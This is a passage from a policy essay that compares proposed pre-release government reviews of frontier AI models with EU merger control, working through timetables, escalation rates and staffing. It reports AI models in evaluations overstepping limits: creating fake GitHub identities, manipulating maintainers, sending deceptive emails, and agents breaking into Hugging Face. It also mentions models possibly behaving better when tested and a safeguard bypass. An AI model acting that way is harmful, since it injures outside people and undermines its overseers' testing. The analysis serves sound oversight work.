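Lawmakers also have to decide which updates count as a new model. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, but doesn't propose any. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a new report after a "substantial modification" and give officials 180 days to define the term. Under Anthropic's more specific rule, a developer would publish a new safety document only if a model is materially more capable in one of four risk areas than anything the developer has released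 before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The four areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research.

### How long a model waits

Lobbying before the American order focused mainly on the length of the review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a version with 30 days.

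Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", selected organisations that use it early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. Press reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but the public gets the model later than the partners, and the order does not limit how much later. As with merger review, the official period may therefore be only part of the delay.

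Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more relevant because the safeguards are nearly final, but it also makes the review expensive because a finished product has to wait. Nolan adds that submitted models are to stay in high-security environments and that employees' access to them would be limited. A developer could then lose some internal use of its best model for a month. This adds to the burden of the review, but it also addresses the risk, which many proposals overlook, that a company could cause harm with a model it has not released.

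S. 5616 allowed more time, giving an official 90 days from "acceptance" of the developer's notice to complete a review. As in merger review, officials could have delayed the start of that period by asking for more information. The bill did not expressly require developers to wait during the 90 days, but it let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation, which could have included a waiting period. Without one, a developer could have released the model the day after sending its notice.

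The FRONTIER Act has no general waiting period. Its time limits apply to emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue against the development, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary would first need a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

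This first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, with written reasons, before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

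If the Secretary suspends a model on 1 March 2027 and the developer requests a hearing on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April and issue any final order by 15 April. An order issued on 15 April expires on 14 July. The suspension could therefore last 135 days before the Secretary had to justify it again. An ordinary merger review that goes through both phases can take 115 working days, or 161 calendar days.

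### What happens when time runs out

OpenAI's plan has the clearest rule on missed deadlines. If CAISI fails to finish an evaluation in time because it lacks staff, hardware or other resources, the developer may release the model without penalty. This looks like deemed clearance in merger law, but a missed deadline would matter less because CAISI would have no power to block a release anyway. It would lose only the chance to inform the public and recommend safeguards beforehand.

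Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan, observes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. A developer that released two models at once might be able to release one without a completed test. A company that wanted government customers would still need CAISI to finish, because OpenAI's plan would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation.

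Under S. 5616, an official who completed a review had five days to tell the developer about a prohibition. The bill had no rule for a review that was still unfinished after 90 days, and a court might have had to decide whether the official could still block the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, delay favours the developer, because an emergency order lapses unless the Secretary acts. The Secretary would also need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order against the same activity.

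Under the American framework, a developer that has lent its model to the government for 30 days can release it whatever the tests found. But the White House order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who tried to keep a model longer.

### Who can stop a release

Trump's order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. But the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the review as "not-so 'voluntary'" because officials can threaten to impose export controls immediately. Developers that refuse to take part risk those controls, which are much blunter than a review.

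The FRONTIER Act would partly close this route by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, and the courts would have to decide whether that was the real one.

Under the bill, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order at the hearing. The developer could go to a federal court in Washington after a final order, but the model would stay suspended unless the court ruled otherwise. For the first 45 days, courts could hear only constitutional claims, so a developer with a good case might lose several weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence.

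Anthropic suggests several ways to limit an agency's power to block a model. A law could let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. The law could also require the agency to ask a court for the remedy. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary ban that ended after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic chose to require a court's approval in the draft bill it circulated in October 2026. That requirement would make blocking a model slower and harder than prohibiting a merger, which the Commission does by its own decision.

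OpenAI would leave the decision to release a model to the developer, which would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. This relies on embarrassment, pressure from customers and later liability to discourage a dangerous release. In their September negotiations, the senators were instead moving towards letting the government block releases. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, according to Stan. The senators were still discussing how much power to give the government, and their main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

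### Which schemes sort models in two stages

S. 5616 came closest to the Commission's method. Officials would have designed a standard evaluation, and every developer of a covered model would have run it and submitted the results. The head of a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office could then have chosen which models to review. Reviewers would have scored the results on standard rubrics, asked for more material where needed, and decided whether the developer had done enough to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They would have compared the model with what a person could do without it.

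The office would also have reported to Congress each year on the number of reviews and their outcomes. Dividing the number of reviews by the number of notices would have given an escalation rate. But the bill had no equivalent of the serious-doubts test. The official "may initiate" a review under the bill, and so could have reviewed every model or none. In the first stage, officials would have relied on developers' tests of their own models, a weaker safeguard than the Commission's questions to customers and rivals. The senators proposed a budget of $50 million, more than three times Third Way's figure for CAISI.

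The American framework sorts models only once, when the NSA decides which are covered. All covered models then face the same maximum of 30 days. Officials can finish reviewing a harmless model sooner, but they have no extended procedure for a worrying one. OpenAI's plan has the same structure, with one evaluation for every model above the threshold. Warner's 45-day period also works this way, at least as an outer limit on access.

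The FRONTIER Act's two steps serve a different purpose, because both apply to a model that officials already consider dangerous. Officials can issue the 45-day order on preliminary evidence, while the 90-day order requires a proper finding. The bill relies on private inspectors for the first look at models, whether harmless or dangerous. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours. It would assess the company's practices as a whole, so a new model could be on sale for months before the next regular report.

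The EU's AI rules have the closest equivalent to the simplified procedure in merger review. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. The code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. Such a model must bring no materially different risks, score no higher on simple tests of dangerous capabilities, and have no known differences in design or safeguards that would raise the risk. Its developer does not need the outside evaluators that the code otherwise requires.

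Judging a model by how far it differs from a known one is a workable substitute for market share, because it does not need a general measure of danger. It suits small updates much better than new frontier models, which are usually more capable than anything before them. The developer makes the first judgement itself. Merging companies can also choose the short form, but Commission officials check that choice before the deal goes ahead. The AI Office has no such chance to check first, because the AI rules do not make developers wait for an answer. The Commission can test a model later, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses.

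### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards that let users get hacking help the model should have refused.

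The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

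The two sides negotiated while the export controls were in force. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government wider early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. About a week before the controls ended, officials let trusted American organisations use Mythos again.

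This was the equivalent of a merger clearance with commitments, except that it came after the product had gone on sale. In a merger case, the Commission would have published a decision with reasons and conditions, whereas a customer that had built Fable into its own products lost access without warning and did not know when it would be restored.

It is hard to say whether the government was right to step in. Anthropic argued that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks, and that Fable's safeguards were much better than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety replied that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, and that Fable posed much the same danger if users could easily remove the safeguards. Both points can be true. The dispute is over how imperfect a safeguard may be, and the government had no published standard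 for that.

A review before release might have found the problem. Outside researchers evidently found it quickly, since the government acted three days after the launch. Officials could not have used the new framework, which they did not finish until August. A 30-day review could have delayed the model by up to 11 days more than the suspension did. Customers would have waited for a new product, which is usually less disruptive than losing one they already use. But holding every covered model for 30 days to avoid one such suspension would also delay all the other models.

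The export controls were a crude remedy for a weak safeguard because they were designed to keep technology from foreigners. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order restricting only certain users, uses or means of access, and the order would have to include steps the developer could take to have it lifted. With such an order, officials might have been able to limit Fable's cyber functions and leave the rest available.

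### The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a select group of government-approved customers that summer at the Trump administration's request, Newsday (2026) reported. The company called the restriction temporary.

A limited release gives testers more time and some evidence from real use, while a few customers already benefit. Merger law has no good equivalent, because companies can rarely complete part of a merger and observe the effects before completing the rest. The two interventions also show that officials can treat developers unequally when there are no fixed rules. Anthropic launched publicly and had to withdraw its models, while OpenAI agreed to a restriction at the start. Both companies learned the terms by dealing with officials. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, published by the London think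 tank Chatham House in 2026, describes the Anthropic case as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control".

Two cases from one summer are too few to estimate an escalation rate. The rate also can't be calculated because the number of releases that officials looked at and took no action on is not public.

### What government testers do, and how fast

CAISI was already testing models before release, under agreements with developers, when Trump signed the June order. But Trump chose the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, to lead the new framework. Days later, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Nolan reports that officials from several agencies will carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

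Outsiders cannot check whether CAISI's unpublished evaluations needed three days or three months per model, or what they missed. The 30-day limit is a political compromise between 14 and 90 days, and nothing public indicates that officials based it on how long a good test takes.

Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The workload may be manageable, since the Commission handles far more merger cases. Deciding what to measure is harder. Khan notes that testers have no agreed methods for assessing loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development, two of the risks OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate. More staff could not quickly produce those methods.

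In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models, found that two released models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The institute had given the models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, internet access and turned off key safeguards. They took 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. They created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real projects, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. Its researchers do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

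By then the US government had already lifted its controls on Mythos 5. The British result suggests that a short check of hacking skill can miss how a model will use that skill when it has a task and an internet connection. It does not prove that lifting the controls was a mistake, because ordinary users do not get the model with its safeguards off.

The incident also shows that a thorough test of a dangerous model can itself cause harm if the testers do not contain the model. Merger review does not carry this risk, because the Commission can study a deal for six months without harming anyone outside it, apart from the delay. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier, and a government that wants in-depth reviews would need similar protections before starting its first one.

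## A two-phase review of AI releases, worked through

Suppose a government sets up a review office for AI models and gives it the European Commission's timetable. Developers must notify the office of certain releases and then wait. The office has 25 working days to screen each model and another 90 to investigate the few that raise concerns. Leaving holidays aside, a developer that completes its notification on Friday 26 February 2027 would have an answer by Friday 2 April, or by Friday 6 August if the office opened an in-depth review.

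### Which releases developers must notify

The FRONTIER Act would set its coverage threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more. A 10²⁶ threshold might therefore cover a company's biggest model and miss several others that are nearly as capable.

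Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* why such triggers become less reliable. Lawmakers assumed that developers improve their models mainly by using more compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. If the gains come from somewhere else, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, the compute figure is no longer a good measure of what the model can do.

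Anthropic has recommended a trigger of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is some reason to take the advice seriously. McCandlish also said that a 10²⁶ trigger on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

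Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, is another candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

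The office could instead apply the rule to companies above a set level of AI revenue or research spending. Each would notify the office of every new model above 10²⁵ operations, and of any smaller model that beats the company's earlier ones on a published set of danger tests. A company can check both conditions itself. To find developers that failed to notify it, the office could copy a method that the research organisation Epoch AI used to find large models from little-known developers. Epoch AI searched public benchmarks and leaderboards for scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have used more than 10²⁵ operations.

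Modified models are harder to cover. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that companies throughout the distribution chain can change a model's risks by training it further or building it into software that lets it take actions. A merger does not change in this way after the Commission has cleared it. The office could require a new notification when the original developer makes such a change, but it could not see every change customers make.

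### A fast track for similar models

The simplified procedure keeps merger review manageable, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a lighter check for models similar to one the office has already cleared. But a lighter check could miss a large gain in capability like the one recent tests found. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted weakness. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network, while GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run.

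A setup error gave the Astra models some extra access at the start, so this one result may overstate the jump. But the security company Irregular also found a rise on its own tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges, which involve real software and hardware, rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. On tests that require an attack from start to finish, it rose from 27% to 59%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

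If an office had cleared GPT-5.6 Sol and then approved its successor without close review, as a similar product from the same company, it would have missed all of this. The developer would have to prove with test results that the new model is similar to the old one, and the office would have to rerun some of the tests before the release.

The tests also need to be hard enough to distinguish between the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, so their scores are identical. But Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median attack took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. The second model is much more useful to a criminal gang that wants to attack a hundred companies. No model that gets full marks on a danger test should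 qualify for the fast track, even if the model it resembles also got full marks.

### What 25 working days can cover

Running an existing test is quick. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, and a dozen runs at the median cost come to about $2,000 in model usage. Building the test had taken five months. So the screen can cover a lot in five weeks, but only if the office has prepared its tests beforehand.

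In the first week, the office would check that it has the model the developer means to release, and repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. It would spend the next two weeks measuring what the model can do in hacking, biology and automated research with its safeguards off. In the fourth week, outside specialists would try to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 had problems with its safeguards three days after its launch. The office would make its decision in the fifth week.

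The screen should also look at what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the company's own figures, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Still, the newer model was more dangerous by one measure and safer by another, which is a reason not to reduce the screen to a single score.

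### What sends a model to in-depth review

A new office could not rely on a phrase as loose as "serious doubts", so the law would have to name the findings that trigger an in-depth review. It could require one if the model, with its safeguards off, completes a dangerous task that no cleared model has completed, if testers defeat the safeguards within a fixed number of hours, or if the model goes beyond its authorised target during a test.

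GPT-6 Astra would have gone to in-depth review under such a rule. So would most models that set a new record, because while progress is fast, nearly every leading model can do something no earlier one could. Four models set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities between September 2024 and April 2025, which suggests five to seven record-setting models a year. An escalation rule based on new abilities would send at least that many models to in-depth review each year, even if legislators had intended a low rate.

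In merger cases, the Commission tries never to open Phase II just because it knows too little. The AI office could not always avoid doing so. If a model scores full marks on the hardest test available, the office knows that the model is capable but not how capable. Ten more working days, like the Phase I extension for commitments, might settle some of these cases. In others, the office would have to open an in-depth review.

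### What the longer review adds

Ninety working days are 18 weeks, or about four months, which is less time than AISI needed to build Zero Energy. An in-depth review therefore can't wait for a new test on that scale unless the office has already started building it. The review can add more attempts to get past the safeguards, an examination of the developer's internal records, interviews with its staff and a hearing.

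Access to internal evidence would help reviewers, but perhaps less than they might hope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw a great deal, and Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An office with legal powers could base a decision on such evidence and show it to a judge in confidence. But METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to read it, and more time would not necessarily have resolved their uncertainty.

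During the review, the developer could offer commitments, such as stronger safeguards or a release limited to known customers. A limited release would be one of the office's best tools because it would make the delay less harmful.

### If time runs out

For AI, the rule on missed deadlines could depend on how the developer releases the model. If the office missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model on its own computers, and the office would keep the power to order changes or a withdrawal later. Publishing the weights would always require a decision from the office. If the office delayed, the developer could ask a court to order it to decide.

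The office would also need to limit how long a developer can wait before the review clock starts. The Commission has no such limit. It would help to publish a checklist for notifications and to treat each notification as complete after three working days unless the office names what is missing.

### Caseload and staff

There is no official count of frontier releases. The Stanford institute HAI counts 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025. In April, The Next Web (2026) had put the figures for that year at 50 and 30, so such counts can grow as researchers find more models. They are also broader than a count of frontier releases would be. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art, having over a million monthly users, or costing over a million dollars to develop.

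A much narrower count would include only models above 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI dates the first such model to February 2025 and projected about 30 by the start of 2027, or roughly 16 a year. The projection may be too high, since McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

The table applies three rates from merger review. The Commission has sent 3% of deals to Phase II since 1990. The share rises to 7% if we add deals that it cleared in Phase I only with commitments, and to 9% if we also add deals withdrawn in Phase I.

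| Escalation rate | In-depth reviews a year, 16 releases | 59 releases | 94 releases | Staff needed for 59 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 7% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 91 |
| 9% | 1.4 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 100 |

No agency has published how much staff time its reviews take, so the staff numbers rest on assumptions. I assume that a screen takes six people for 25 working days and an in-depth review takes 20 people for 90 working days. I also assume that the office builds four new tests a year, each with ten people for five months, and that everyone works 220 days a year. Screening then takes 40 people and building tests takes 17, whatever the escalation rate.

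At an assumed $300,000 per person, 91 staff would cost $27 million a year. That is nearly twice Third Way's figure for CAISI's whole budget, but small compared with what the developers spend.

A good fast track would save more staff than a lower escalation rate. If 40 of the 59 models qualified for a ten-day check by two people, screening would need 17 people instead of 40. Cutting the escalation rate from 7% to 3% would save about 20.

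Average staffing is also a misleading guide with so few cases. At four in-depth reviews a year, the office would have one or two under way on average, but if they arrive at random it would have three or more about a fifth of the time. Three at once need 60 people, compared with the average of 34. The Commission can borrow staff from other merger cases, but a small AI office would have to use its screeners, just when several new models are likely to be waiting for screening.

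### A larger loss from a mistake

The merger rates are not necessarily right for AI, because the best rate depends on the cost of a mistake. Under the rule from the 400-deal example, an in-depth review is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds the review's cost divided by the loss it would avert. Every number in the new example is an assumption. An in-depth review costs $300 million, nearly all of it from delaying a valuable product for four months, and averts half of the loss from a harmful model. The screen sorts 59 releases into four groups. Two releases show strong warning signs and have a 10% chance each of causing serious harm, four have a 2% chance each, 12 have a 0.5% chance each and 41 have a 0.05% chance each.

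| Loss from one harmful release | Chance of harm needed | Releases escalated | Harmful releases cleared by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 60% | 0 | One every 3 years |
| $10 billion | 6% | 2 (3%) | One every 6 years |
| $50 billion | 1.2% | 6 (10%) | One every 12 years |
| $200 billion | 0.3% | 18 (31%) | One every 49 years |
| $2 trillion | 0.03% | 59 (100%) | None |

Sending 3% of releases to in-depth review, as the Commission does with mergers, is the right rate if a harmful release causes about $10 billion in damage. At $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophe, no in-depth reviews would be justified. At $2 trillion, the office should skip the screen and investigate every release in depth. That would take about 480 reviewers, which a government could afford, but the delays would cost about $17 billion a year.

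Lowering the cost of delay affects which models to escalate as much as a larger loss does. Suppose developers may sell a model to known customers during the in-depth review, and this cuts the cost of a review to $75 million. With a loss of $10 billion, the chance of harm needed to justify escalation falls from 6% to 1.5%, and the office should escalate six models instead of two.

### Harm before release

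The standstill obligation works for mergers because the harm starts when the companies combine. A model can do damage before it is released. Agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, for example, and a rule that only forbids release would not have stopped them.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that hardly anyone would steal a drug that had failed its trials in order to use it, but somebody might well steal an unreleased AI model. They therefore ask whether approval should cover large training runs or the operation of big data centres. That would be closer to licensing a factory than to merger control.

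A smaller change would be to require developers to notify the office earlier, before they let a model act on their own systems or give it internet access for testing. The 25 days would still start when they ask to release the model. The office would not have to approve the internal use, but it could inspect how the company contains the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would be there during the months that a release review doesn't cover, though at Anthropic's invitation.

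### Withdrawing a model, recalling weights and undoing a merger

A mistaken clearance is easier to correct for an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers than for a merger. The developer can switch the model off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while undoing a merger is slow and expensive and may not fully restore the original position. The Cato Institute notes that Fable 5 came back with new guardrails, which limit its abilities and pass users to weaker models more often, so the government got a change in the product as well as a pause. But customers lost the service in the meantime, and withdrawing a model can't reverse an attack that somebody has already carried out with its help.

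A developer cannot recall published weights, and users can strip out the safeguards. A harmful model that does $100 million of damage a week causes a loss of $400 million if the developer withdraws it after four weeks. By the formula, a $300 million in-depth review would then cost more than it is expected to save, even if the office were certain of the harm. If copies of the weights stay in use for two years, the loss is $10.4 billion, and a review is worth its cost once the chance of harm reaches about 6%. The same model should therefore face a much stricter screen if its developer plans to publish the weights. The exception is damage that comes all at once, such as an epidemic, because withdrawing the model would be too late whether or not the weights were published.

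### Objections to approval before release

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that developers work in cycles of months while government reviews take much longer. The US air safety regulator takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Castro also argues that foreign developers would continue their work, and anyone could download their open-weight models. The delay would then hurt the United States without keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

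A binding limit of 25 working days addresses the comparison with aircraft, at least if the office also limits the time before notification, but not the point about foreign models. If an equivalent set of weights will appear abroad six months later, a review at home can avert at most six months of harm, which weakens the case for long investigations. Defenders could use those months to repair their systems, whose flaws Castro considers the real problem. The value of the delay depends on how far behind the foreign models are, and that can change within a year.

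Castro also worries that once a company needs permission to release a product, officials can withhold that permission to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Castro gives the example of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Cato shares this worry and adds that officials would be more tempted to retaliate when people use the product to express themselves. Castro would rather give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with their developers, who have mostly not objected to such access.

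I think this is the most serious objection to having a review at all, but Cato's own account of 2026 partly answers it. Officials restricted Fable on verbal evidence, without a report from an expert evaluation, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted. Cato dislikes formal pre-approval but judges this informal version worse in some ways, because a formal process at least provides reasons, appeals and congressional oversight. Castro's preferred arrangement would, as Castro concedes, leave open what officials may do with the test results.

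The record of merger control is mildly encouraging, since most studies found no sign that the Commission favours European companies. A similar study of an AI office would have to wait, because Bergman and colleagues studied 96 mergers, and an office that opens four in-depth reviews a year would need more than twenty years to reach that number. Until then, published reasons and quick access to a court would have to serve as the safeguards against favouritism.

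Carpenter and Ezell instead question whether approval can work for such a product. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This is possible for medicines because the regulator can tell one molecule from another, knows which companies are developing them, and can see that trials are taking place. Above all, it knows roughly what can go wrong. For example, doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability.

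For frontier models, they argue, nobody can yet do that. Some harms can be listed but not given a probability, and there may be others that no one has imagined. They recall that American regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement is also weak, even for medicines. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

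This is a problem for the formula in the last example, because the office would not have numbers like the 10% and 0.05%. The escalation rule above therefore relies on things that testers can observe. A hacking test then serves as what drug regulators call a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as the shrinking of a tumour, that stands in for the outcome people care about. Surrogates can mislead, and nobody has yet shown how well success on a simulated network predicts attacks on real companies.

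In one respect, approval suits AI releases better than it suits mergers. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug company behaves well with its regulator because it will need approval for its next product. Leading AI developers would have the same motive because they release several models a year, whereas a merging company may never file again and has less to lose by misleading the regulator.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI releases. The first American drug law, passed in 1906, let the government remove products from sale but not veto new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and didn't require proof that they work until 1962. Regulators could learn from reporting requirements for AI in the same way. But Carpenter and Ezell also recognize that strict rules may have to come first, because the worst harms might leave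 no good way to recover.

The opposite complaint is that a screen which clears more than nine in ten models is far too weak. Its tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, a model may behave well only while it is being tested, and a model is approved automatically if the reviewer misses the deadline. The standard of proof is an even bigger problem, because under merger law the Commission must clear a deal unless harm is more likely than not. Suppose an in-depth review found a 10% chance that a model would cause $50 billion of damage, and the release was worth $1 billion. The expected loss would be $5 billion, but an office bound by the merger standard would still have to approve the release.

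I think the complaint about the standard is right, and a government that copied the two phases should not copy the standard. The office should be able to block a release, or attach conditions to it, when the expected harm clearly exceeds the benefit, even if harm is unlikely. This would give more discretion to officials who can't calculate the odds well, which is what Castro and Cato fear. Requiring a specific test result behind every refusal would limit that discretion, but the office would miss some dangers that no test had picked up.
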